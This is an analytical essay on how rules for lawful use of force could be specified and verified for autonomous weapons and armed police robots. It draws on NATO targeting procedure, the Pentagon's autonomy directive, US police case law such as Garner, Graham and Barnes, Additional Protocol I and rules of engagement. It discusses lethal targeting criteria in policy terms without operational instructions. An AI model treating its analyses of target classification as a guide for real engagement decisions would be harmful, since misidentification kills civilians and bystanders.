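# Specifying and verifying discrimination for autonomous systems authorized to use force

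## What it means for a machine to tell a lawful target from everyone else

Discrimination, also called distinction, here means telling the people and things against which force is lawful from everyone and everything else. Police officers and soldiers do this under different laws, and both sometimes get it wrong. Weapons that find and strike their own targets already do part of it, so far mostly against missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are widening the range of targets and settings. Governments and engineers therefore have to work out how to write the rules precisely enough to build a machine that follows them, and how to check whether it does.

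A figure stands in a doorway at dusk, holding something dark. Whoever or whatever decides whether to shoot faces four questions, and a detector that always identifies the object correctly answers only the first. That question is whether the object is a pistol, a phone or a torch, which is a matter of perception, so a better camera helps. The second is what the person intends. This is harder because no sensor measures intention, and an observer has to infer it from posture, movement, words and whatever happened a minute earlier. The third is whether force is necessary, which depends on events that have not happened yet. The person might put the object down on command, or the observer might be able to step behind a wall and wait. The fourth is whether anyone else is at risk, including people the observer cannot see, such as a child in the hallway behind the figure.

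### The chain from sensing to record

The decision has six steps. Sensing gathers images, sound or radar returns. Classification turns them into labels, such as "adult holding a handgun", usually with a confidence score. Legal judgement applies the rule in force to those labels and to the circumstances. Authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it. The last two steps are the action and the record of what happened. An error can occur at any step, and a correct result at one does not guarantee a correct result at the next. For example, "man with a rifle" may be an accurate label for a farmer, a bank guard or a soldier about to surrender.

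Armed forces spread the work of selecting a target over many people and a good deal of time. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes NATO's joint targeting cycle, the procedure by which the alliance chooses what to attack. Political leaders first decide which kinds of target may enter the process. Analysts locate and describe candidates, and reviewers check the intelligence, the legal status of each candidate and the rules of engagement (the orders on when, where and against whom a force may act). Planners then rank what is left. Before striking, the attacking unit must still make a positive identification, which means confirming that the person or object in front of it is the one on the approved list. Urgent targets go through the same process faster and with less paperwork. A weapon that "selects its own targets" normally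 performs only the last few steps of this process.

Machines already handle much of the sensing and classification. The US programme Project Maven detects, classifies and tracks objects in video and satellite imagery. Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks whether a suspect telephone is at a particular address before generating an alert. Sari calls such tools decision-support systems because at least one human decision comes between their output and any use of force. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible has proved harder to automate.

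Engineers automated the action step earliest. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input during the engagement. It can do so because people made most of the legal judgments beforehand, when they set it to engage incoming missiles and aircraft over water, where there are few civilians. A machine can also easily keep a record, provided its designers decided in advance what to store.

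The disagreement is over legal judgement. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target in law and singling out the particular person or object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has suggested that an operator must complete the whole duty before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari answers that this is impossible for a weapon sent to look for any vehicle of a certain type, because nobody can verify a target that has not yet been found. The rule against excessive civilian harm raises the same problem, since nobody can weigh the harm around a target before knowing which target it is. Sari's logic is hard to fault. If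 Sari is right, some of the checking must happen after launch, either by the machine or by a person who stays in contact with it.

Authorization concerns responsibility more than skill. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, hold that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law. On that view, a commander can authorize force hours ahead, or against a whole class of targets at once, but cannot delegate that decision to the weapon.

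### Degrees of autonomy

Four terms describe how people and machines divide the steps in the chain. The wording for most of them comes from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons.

A person steers, aims and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance. The robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016 worked this way. A semi-autonomous weapon engages (uses force on) only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Fully autonomous" usually means that nobody supervises the weapon. The Pentagon has no separate category for unsupervised weapons. Its term "autonomous weapon system" covers any weapon that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", whether or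 not someone could override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", though the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so a missile that searches an area for any tank of that model counts as autonomous, even if the hardware is identical. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous as long as crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

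In a "semi-autonomous" weapon, the machine may still do the discriminating. The Department of Defense allows such weapons to acquire, track, identify and prioritize potential targets, cue them to the operator and time the shot, so long as the operator keeps control over selection. An operator who sees a highlighted figure in a doorway and presses a button has selected a target, even if the judgement that the figure was armed came entirely from the machine.

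The definition is disputed. Lundgren and Wood call the American wording the "standard view" because the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use something close to it, but they find it too loose. Read literally, it covers combat dogs and arguably soldiers, who also select and engage targets. It also covers landmines, which the Department of Defense has to exclude from its directive by name, and even chatbots that choose people online and send them propaganda. Yet it excludes a weapon that is temporarily broken, because the weapon cannot select anything while broken.

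Other definitions of an autonomous weapon are more demanding. Britain's Ministry of Defence once required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that such a weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that this prejudges the debate, because nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites itself, so any weapon that met the definition would be illegal from the start. Their objection goes too far. Every running computer changes its internal states, and Taddeo and Blanchard say only that a system "may also" be able to change its own rules.

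Their own proposal is more useful than that dispute. They start with machine-based weapon systems that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. They then add the details a given discussion needs: which functions are autonomous, to what degree, and whether the weapon attacks people or objects. A system that tracks a target a soldier has already identified poses much less of a problem than one that finds the target and leaves the tracking to the soldier. Discrimination depends on these details, which the word "autonomous" alone does not specify.

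Official wording is also changing. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Since then, according to Lundgren and Wood, government experts meeting in Geneva have settled on one that is close to the American text but limited to systems that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. In June, the US president ordered the Pentagon directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

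Analysts also disagree about what the update should change. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argue that the definition should extend to software that picks targets and directs other weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means but favours updating the existing terms. Bondar and Mande have a point about where mistakes arise, since a drone can fly exactly as directed and still end up at the wrong house. But their proposal is very broad. It would cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include tools that only advise.

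### Right and wrong decisions

Whoever or whatever decides, the result for any one person falls into one of four cells.

| | The person is a real threat or lawful target | The person is neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Force** | Correct use of force: the object is a gun and its holder is about to fire | False positive: the object is a phone |
| **No force** | False negative: the gun goes unrecognized and its holder shoots | Correct restraint: the phone's owner goes back indoors |

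A false positive usually harms the person wrongly identified as a threat, while a false negative harms the officer, the soldier or a bystander. With a given detector, the operator can make one error less common by moving the threshold, the level of certainty at which the system acts, but this makes the other more common. Only a better detector, or more time and information, reduces both. The number of each error in service also depends on the base rate, the proportion of real threats among everyone the system looks at.

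An autonomous weapon has to engage lawful targets as well as avoid everyone else, because a machine that never fires has no false positives but is no use to a military. The Department of Defense directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it does not give a number for "acceptable".

The table records whether a decision matched the facts, but courts and commanders often judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the person making it knew. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun has produced a false positive even if a court later excuses the mistake. The table also covers only one person at a time. A shot that correctly hits a gunman and then kills the child behind him is recorded only in the top left cell unless someone counts the child separately.

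### Specification, verification and validation

To test whether a machine follows a rule, engineers first need a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check. Suppose the rule is that a sentry gun must never fire on someone who is surrendering. "Is surrendering" is a predicate, a condition that the system must evaluate as true or false, and no camera detects it directly. An engineer might therefore specify that the gun must hold fire on anyone who keeps both hands above the shoulders for one second.

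Suppose the specification for an autonomous gun prohibits it from firing on anyone with both hands raised. Verification checks whether the gun meets this specification. Testers present it with people of different heights, in rain and in poor light, and look for any case in which it fires on someone with both hands up. Validation checks whether the specification covers everyone who is surrendering. This one omits a soldier with a broken arm who raises one hand, another who lies face down, and a third who waves a white cloth at waist height. The gun could fire on all three and still pass verification.

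More testing against the same sentence would never reveal the problem, so someone who knows how people surrender has to examine the sentence itself. The Department of Defense requires both verification and validation of autonomous weapons but defines neither term in its glossary. For systems that use AI, it wants evidence that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", but a weapon can meet that standard even if the requirements are wrong.

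### Why police and soldiers need different rules

Police generally act on what a person is doing. An officer may shoot someone only because of the danger that person poses at that moment, and the justification ends when the danger does. Soldiers in an armed conflict may also attack people because of their status. A soldier may lawfully shoot a member of the enemy's armed forces even while he is making a phone call, and largely regardless of whether he is holding a weapon.

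A person's status does not always determine whether they are a lawful target, and some of the exceptions depend on conduct. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A soldier at a checkpoint, trying to tell whether an approaching driver means harm, faces a problem much like a police officer's. But the law of armed conflict allows an attack on a military target that will foreseeably kill some civilians, if their deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the law governing ordinary policing has no such allowance.

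A specification that is correct for armed conflict is wrong for policing, and vice versa. A machine built to recognize enemy soldiers would find no lawful targets when policing a city street, and one that used force only against imminent threats would miss many targets that the law of war permits.

Evidence that a machine performs well on one kind of target does not transfer easily to another either. Physical features sometimes reveal a target's status, as with the shape of a warship or the speed of an incoming missile, and Lundgren and Wood observe that machines are generally more reliable at identifying platforms than at judging whether a person is a combatant. Police rarely face targets that can be identified this way. Phalanx's decades of service against missiles at sea give almost no information about how a machine would judge the person in the doorway.

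## How police rules on force are written

An American police officer who shoots someone is subject to three layers of rules. The Constitution sets a national minimum through the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable" seizures, and courts treat shooting a person to stop them as a seizure. State legislatures can set stricter limits by statute, and a police agency can adopt a policy stricter than either. A victim can sue over a constitutional violation, but the doctrine of qualified immunity shields the officer from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established the right. Breaking a criminal statute can lead to prosecution, and breaking policy usually leads to discipline. Anyone writing a specification for a police machine would have to choose a layer first, because a shot can satisfy the statute and still violate the Constitution.

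### Three Supreme Court cases

In October 1974, Memphis police officer Elton Hymon answered a burglary call and saw someone run across a back yard and stop at a six-foot fence. The suspect was Edward Garner, a teenager who had taken ten dollars and a purse. With his flashlight, Hymon could see Garner's face and hands, and he was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. Hymon called out "police, halt" and, when Garner began to climb the fence, shot him in the back of the head.

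A Tennessee statute let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled after notice. The Memphis police policy was slightly narrower but still allowed deadly force in burglary cases, so Officer Hymon had complied with both. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court still found the shooting unconstitutional. It ruled that police may use deadly force to stop an escape only if it is necessary and the officer has probable cause (reasonable grounds, well short of proof) to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others.

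This replaced a common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon who could not otherwise be caught. The rule dated from a time when nearly all felonies carried the death penalty, but by 1985 many felonies involved no violence. It also predated police handguns. Officers who could kill only hand to hand had to put themselves in danger to do so, while a pistol let them kill someone at a distance who threatened nobody. The same reasoning bears on armed robots, whose operators can kill from safety.

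Department policies, the lowest layer of rules, influenced constitutional law, the highest. The Supreme Court noted that 86.8% of departmental and municipal policies already barred deadly force against felons in general, while 7.5% explicitly allowed it. The justices doubted that the power was essential to making arrests, since most departments managed without it.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the test of reasonableness to all force in arrests and stops. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, hurried into a convenience store in Charlotte, saw the queue and hurried out. An officer who had seen only this found it suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored his friend's explanation, and Graham suffered a broken foot. The first officer later learned that Graham had done nothing wrong in the store.

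Lower courts had been considering, among other things, whether officers acted maliciously. The justices dropped that question and held that force must be "objectively reasonable" given the facts facing the officer, whatever the officer's motives. Courts should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. They must take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for split-second judgements. Ignoring motive makes the test easier to apply to a machine, but the reasonable-officer standard makes it harder, because the allowance for split-second judgements reflects human limits that a machine may not share.

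An officer may also act reasonably in a situation that someone else's lie created. In *Tuttle v. Gallegos* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a Houston officer had not violated the rights of two people he shot dead during a drug raid, one of whom had fired on police. A colleague had obtained the warrant with a false affidavit.

Some appeals courts judged an officer's use of force only by the moment of danger, an approach the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In 2016 Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes outside Houston over unpaid tolls. Barnes restarted the car and began to pull away. Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, with his head above the roof and no view inside, fired twice, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only the two seconds between Felix stepping onto the sill and firing his first shot, when an officer clinging to a moving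 car could reasonably fear for his life.

A unanimous Supreme Court held that the inquiry into a use of force "has no time limit". The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent. In an earlier case, police had shot at a driver whose car had almost stopped. The shooting was lawful partly because he had just led them on a five-minute chase, at times above 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away. A detector that classifies one video frame at a time has even less context than the lower courts, which considered only two seconds of the encounter.

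The justices did not decide whether it counts against officers if they created the danger themselves, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. At the end of 2025, Police1's *SCOTUS year in review* still listed this among the unanswered questions.

### What courts have done since *Barnes*

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), decided that September, the Fifth Circuit considered the whole stop, found the shooting reasonable and ruled for Felix again. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the opinion. In 2024, while the narrower rule still bound him, he had written that he would have found the shooting unreasonable on the same facts if he could have considered everything.

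One change was a separate opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, which Higginbotham cited repeatedly. Kavanaugh, joined by three other justices, argued that an officer has no safe option when a driver pulls away. Police may never find a driver they let go, and the flight may be a sign of a worse crime. Chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. Shooting at tyres often fails, and climbing onto the car endangers everyone. The Barnes family's lawyers returned to the Supreme Court with a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which challenges what they call the "Risk of Flight Rule". Their worry has some basis, since many drivers who flee a traffic stop are dangerous only because they are fleeing. If flight alone can justify a shooting, little remains of the limit set in *Garner*.

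In another case, the Eighth Circuit refused immunity to an officer named Bauer, who had fired a projectile launcher at an unarmed man named Marks. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider in light of the wider test in *Barnes*. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the Eighth Circuit again refused immunity, explaining that it had never applied the moment-of-threat rule in the case. Marks's lawyers say in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that by August Bauer was asking the Supreme Court to intervene again.

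The Eighth Circuit's account of its own practice is open to question because the Fifth Circuit lists it among four circuits that had applied the narrow rule. The difference could matter in Minnesota, where an immigration agent shot and killed the driver Renee Good in January 2026. One news outlet suggested that the legal analysis might depend on 399 milliseconds. Milburn's *Looking Beyond the Moment of Threat* says that before *Barnes*, a court there would have considered only that split second.

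### Stricter rules: the United Nations and California

International standards restrict police use of force more than the US Constitution does. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which are guidance for governments and not a treaty, require officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Officers may use force only if other means are ineffective or hold no promise of working, and the force must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to the aim. They may fire at people only against grave dangers, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning with enough time for the person to respond, unless that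 would endanger someone or be plainly pointless.

In the Houston highway case, the result of the UN test would depend on whether police could have let Barnes go and traced the car later. Kavanaugh also considered that option, but as one of several risky choices. An officer applying the UN principles would have to rule it out before shooting.

States can close part of this gap. Since 2020, section 835a of California's Penal Code has limited deadly force mainly to cases in which an officer reasonably believes it is necessary against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A threat is imminent if a reasonable officer would believe that the person has the "present ability, opportunity, and apparent intent" to cause that harm immediately. The statute also includes the officer's conduct before the shooting among the relevant circumstances, which partly answers the question that *Barnes*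 left open.

A local department then turns the statute into instructions. The policy of the Indio Police Department, in southern California, draws on both section 835a and *Graham*. Officers need not retreat from someone who resists arrest, but the policy does not count "tactical repositioning" as retreat, so an officer cannot use the rule on retreat to justify refusing to step behind a wall. The policy also lists factors that officers should consider "as time and circumstances permit" when judging whether force is reasonable. An officer with half a second may skip most of them, so a programmer could not treat the list as a checklist.

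### The *Garner* rule, condition by condition

The rule on fleeing suspects is among the most precise in American police law, which makes it a fair test of how much a machine could check. In logical form, deadly force is permissible only if:

*the suspect is escaping* AND *the suspect is dangerous* AND *nothing less would stop the escape* AND (*the officer gave a warning* OR *a warning was not feasible*)

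The Court gave two ways to show that a suspect is dangerous. Either the suspect is using a weapon to threaten the officer, or the officer has probable cause to think that the suspect committed a violent crime, meaning one that involved inflicting or threatening serious physical harm. Written out in full, the rule has nine predicates. Some are directly observable. Others must be inferred from what can be observed. The rest are evaluative, meaning that people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the predicate is met.

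| Predicate | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect is running away | Directly observable | A view of the suspect's movements |
| The suspect is holding a weapon | Directly observable | A clear view of the hands |
| The suspect is threatening the officer with it | Inferred | Words, posture, where the weapon points |
| The suspect has committed a violent crime | Inferred | Witnesses, radio reports, earlier events |
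| The evidence amounts to probable cause | Evaluative | A judgement about how much evidence is enough |
| The threat to life or limb is significant | Evaluative | A prediction, and a view of how much risk is too much |
| Nothing less would stop the escape | Inferred | A prediction about options nobody tried |
| A warning was feasible | Evaluative | A judgement about time and danger |
| The officer gave a warning | Directly observable | A sound recording |

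Hymon could check the observable conditions himself. With a flashlight, he could see that Garner was fleeing and that his hands appeared empty, and he knew he had shouted. The case depended on whether an apparently unarmed burglar was dangerous, and a better view of the yard would not have answered that.

Even an observable predicate can be disputed. In the Fifth Circuit case *Ramirez v. Granado* (2025), a passenger named Estevan Ramirez ran off with a pistol in one hand after a car chase in Texas. The dispatcher had described the car's occupants as "armed and dangerous". Officer Jonathan Granado shouted "he's got a gun", fired once, and then fired six more times as Ramirez ran. Four bullets hit Ramirez in the back of the head and shoulders, and seconds later Granado asked a colleague, "did he have a gun?"

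Granado said that Ramirez had been swinging the pistol towards the officers. Granado's body camera did not show this, his colleague denied that Ramirez had pointed the gun, and the bullets had travelled from back to front. The appeals court ruled that a jury must decide whether Granado had seen a gun and whether Ramirez had swung it. Ramirez was armed, but the legal test is what the officer perceived, so that fact alone could not decide the case in Granado's favor. A good log could show what a machine had detected before it fired, but not whether the person was threatening anyone.

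Even correct answers to all nine predicates would not settle whether a shooting was lawful. In *Barnes*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that there is no "easy-to-apply legal test" or "on/off switch" for police force. The conditions in *Garner* guide a judgement about the whole situation, and a program that returned "lawful" whenever they were met would sometimes be stricter than the law and sometimes looser.

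### Why the law uses standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance which facts lead to which result, as in "officers may shoot any fleeing felon". A standard, such as "force must be reasonable", leaves some of that judgment to whoever applies it. Rules are easier to follow and to check, but they can give bad results in cases their drafters did not foresee. The fleeing-felon rule allowed the killing of an apparently unarmed teenager over a burglary. Under the moment-of-threat rule, judges could not consider how Felix came to be on the side of a moving car. In both cases the justices replaced a rule with a standard.

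Judges wrote most of these standards, and legislatures often adopted their language. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court said that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application" because encounters differ too much. In *Garner*, Tennessee and Memphis argued that standards were too hard to apply in a hurry, warning of "impossible, split-second evaluations of unknowable facts". The Court replied that officers already made equally hard judgements in other situations, and that states with similar limits had reported no difficulty.

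The judges were probably right to choose a standard for human officers, but that choice made outcomes less predictable. Higginbotham's two views of the Houston shooting show that an experienced judge can apply the same standard to the same events and reach opposite answers. Courts also decide much of what a standard means afterwards, when they review what happened. A machine needs a working definition of "significant threat" before anyone switches it on, so its designers would make choices that the law currently leaves to officers, judges and juries.

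### Rules for police robots

Legislation on armed robots consists mostly of rules about who may put weapons on a machine and includes little about whom the machine may target.

The best-known case is the Dallas killing of July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot dead five police officers and was holding out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated it. Because people were in control throughout, the legal questions were the ordinary ones about deadly force. One fact was unusual: the officers at the controls were out of his line of fire, so the case for killing him rested on the danger to others. (A machine's own claim to self-defence would be weaker still.)

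San Francisco tried to set a policy in advance. In November 2022 its Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill with robots, remotely controlled by a person, in extreme situations when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. After a public outcry, the board reversed itself about a week later and replaced this standard with a flat rule prohibiting the practice.

By the end of 2017, at least eight states, including Maine, Virginia and Florida, had already barred police from using armed drones, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. Disagreement over whether to exempt police has hindered more recent bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed a ban on weaponized drones with no exception for police, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom's reason, quoted in Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized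 drones*, was that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of hiding with less-lethal force.

The California Legislature's *CA SB93* took the opposite approach. It would have fined people up to $2,000 for operating an armed robot but exempted government officials acting within their jobs. The bill died on 2 February 2026, according to the *CA SB93* page on LegiScan, a legislative tracker. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) would prohibit robots and drones with mounted weapons. It would also exempt police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Neither bill would do much to restrain police, who are the most likely to use such machines on a suspect.

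At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado now have drones for use against attackers, made by a Texas company, Mithril Defense, according to *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (Reynolds, 2026). The drones can flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram a person at 60 miles per hour. Deltona High School in Florida was the first to install them. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (Von Quednow, 2026) puts the time to incapacitate an attacker at about a minute.

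*Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a system in which people also remain in control but share the decision. A teacher can activate it by reporting a threat, and remote pilots then fly the drones. The teacher may never have seen the attacker, and the pilot has to pick that person out through a camera, in corridors where students and perhaps armed police are also running.

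Whether a ban on armed drones covers these machines depends on how the law defines a weapon. New York's proposed ban names chemical agents. San Francisco's ban applies only to robots and only to deadly force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls that inadequate and wants bans to cover drones and every kind of bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray. Its analyst Guariglia (2026) warns in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that legislators have "precious little time" to act.

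Newsom's objection to a total ban is serious because a robot that forces a gunman into the open may spare police from having to shoot him. The United Nations principles support part of each position. They encourage governments to develop non-lethal weapons so that police kill less often, but also call for careful evaluation of those weapons to protect uninvolved people. For a drone that rams at 60 miles per hour in a school, that evaluation would have to measure how often the pilot picks the wrong person.

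## How military rules on whom to attack are written

Unlike police law, the law of armed conflict begins by sorting people and things into categories, and much of its text concerns the boundaries between them. The central document is Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. It still accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Few soldiers read the protocol, because commanders and military lawyers first turn it into orders, changing the wording as they do.

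### Combatants, civilians and objects

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives.

Combatants are members of a state's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains. They have a right to fight, and the enemy may attack them even while they sleep or retreat. In return they must make themselves recognizable, usually by wearing a uniform. According to the ICRC, states argued for a long time over how strict this duty should be. Powerful, well-equipped states wanted clearly identified combatants. Weaker states wanted to call on more people and to keep fighting under occupation, which is almost impossible for fighters who must always be identifiable.

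For wars between states, the ICRC's *Civilian person* defines a civilian as anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising against an invader. Governments avoid the word "combatant" in the law on civil wars, mainly because they do not want to give rebels a right to fight. In those wars, civilians are people who belong neither to the state's forces nor to an organized armed group. Armed groups seldom issue uniforms or publish membership lists, so this definition is much harder to apply from a distance.

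Article 52 sets a two-part test for whether an object may be attacked. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first part by its nature, while a school can meet it by use if soldiers move in. The school regains its protection when they leave.

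Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective and those expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues from this text that distinction mostly governs how people use a weapon. Suppose an autonomous anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for armour. Using it near a building site may be unlawful, but the weapon itself is not, and the same error rate would matter little in empty desert. The argument is sound but incomplete, because Article 51 also prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. This is one reason states conduct legal reviews of new weapons before fielding them.

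Article 57 adds precautions. Attackers must verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Most of these duties require only what is feasible.

### When conduct changes a person's status

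Under the protocol, civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. The protocol does not define direct participation, but the ICRC's test has three conditions. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be meant to support one side against the other.

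Laying a mine on a patrol route meets all three conditions, but growing food that fighters will eat does not. Driving ammunition is harder to classify. On the ICRC's reading, a civilian who drives it to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives it from a factory to a port is not, even though a camera above the road would record the same truck and load in both cases.

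Lawyers also disagree about how long the loss of protection lasts. A farmer might lay mines on some nights and work his fields by day. The ICRC holds that he regains protection between attacks unless he has taken on a continuous combat role in an armed group. The US Department of Defense rejects this "revolving door" protection for people who fight repeatedly. Even a system with a complete record of the farmer's movements would need someone to choose between these two readings.

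Combatants can gain protection as well. Article 41 forbids attacks on an enemy who is in the attacker's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend himself. He is protected only if he also refrains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. The prohibition covers anyone an attacker *should* recognize as being in this position, so failing to notice is no defence.

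The law requires people who are surrendering to make their intention clear through a recognized sign, such as laying down arms and raising their hands, showing a white flag, or calling out. Aircraft can waggle their wings and ships can lower their flags. Critics of autonomous weapons say that machines cannot recognize surrender because they cannot read intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that reading intentions is unnecessary because machines can reliably recognize these signs, and that some existing systems already do.

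This is a good answer to the claim that recognizing surrender requires mind-reading. It is weaker evidence that machines can recognize surrender, because a weapon that reliably detects one sign, like the sentry gun built to recognize raised hands, can still miss the others.

Wounds are harder still to judge, since an injured soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. The same article compares infantry clearing a trench with a helicopter crew supporting them. The infantry can hear screams and look at a man before firing, so the law requires more of them than of the crew. That may be fair to helicopter crews, but the same standard would require less recognition of the wounded from a weapon with poor sensors. The duty to choose means of attack carefully would not fully solve this problem, because Article 57 defines that duty in terms of harm to civilians, and a wounded soldier is not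 a civilian.

### What to do in doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions provides that, in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Article 52 makes a similar presumption about objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools. Neither specifies how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt were enough, almost no attack would be lawful, since a commander is rarely free of it, but requiring serious doubt would protect far fewer people. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect troops.

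For years the United States denied that customary law required commanders to presume, when in doubt, that people and objects were protected from attack. The Department of Defense took this position in the first edition of its *Law of War Manual* in 2015, adding that no rule prevented commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. In July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

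The revision matters most when information is missing. Suppose a drone's camera shows a man on a road at night, and nobody knows anything else about him. The 2015 text gave no default, but the 2023 text requires the attacker to have some positive reason to think he is a lawful target. An engineer could turn that into a rule that "unknown" means "do not engage". The manual still does not specify how strong that reason must be.

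The treaty's presumption covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian, but not doubt about whether a soldier has surrendered. For surrender, the test under Article 41 is what the attacker should have recognized.

### From the treaty to a soldier's card

Rules of engagement combine law with policy and tactics. They may be stricter than the law, for example by requiring a general's approval for strikes in a city, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. In the US system, they give a soldier two main grounds for firing.

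Military rules allow soldiers to attack people because of their status or their conduct. A senior authority can declare a force hostile, after which soldiers may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything threatening. Otherwise, soldiers may respond to a hostile act or hostile intent. The Pentagon's standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, including force used to obstruct their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and soldiers have to infer it from the facts known to them at the time. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, whereas California's statute on police shootings requires a threat of immediate harm.

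The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how an order changes as it passes down the chain of command. It started with the legal duty to verify targets. To apply this duty, the theatre command, which ran the ground war, declared Iraqi military and paramilitary forces hostile, effective on order, and required troops to have positive identification before engaging. It then put the essentials on a card for soldiers to carry, which defined positive identification as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Soldiers without positive identification were to contact the next higher commander for a decision.

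The card was more practical than the treaty because it gave soldiers instructions on what to do next, but it was less complete. It replaced the treaty's presumption of civilian status with an instruction to ask someone else, and the rule on excessive harm with an instruction to minimize collateral damage. It kept, almost unchanged and in one sentence, the ban on attacking people who had surrendered or were out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

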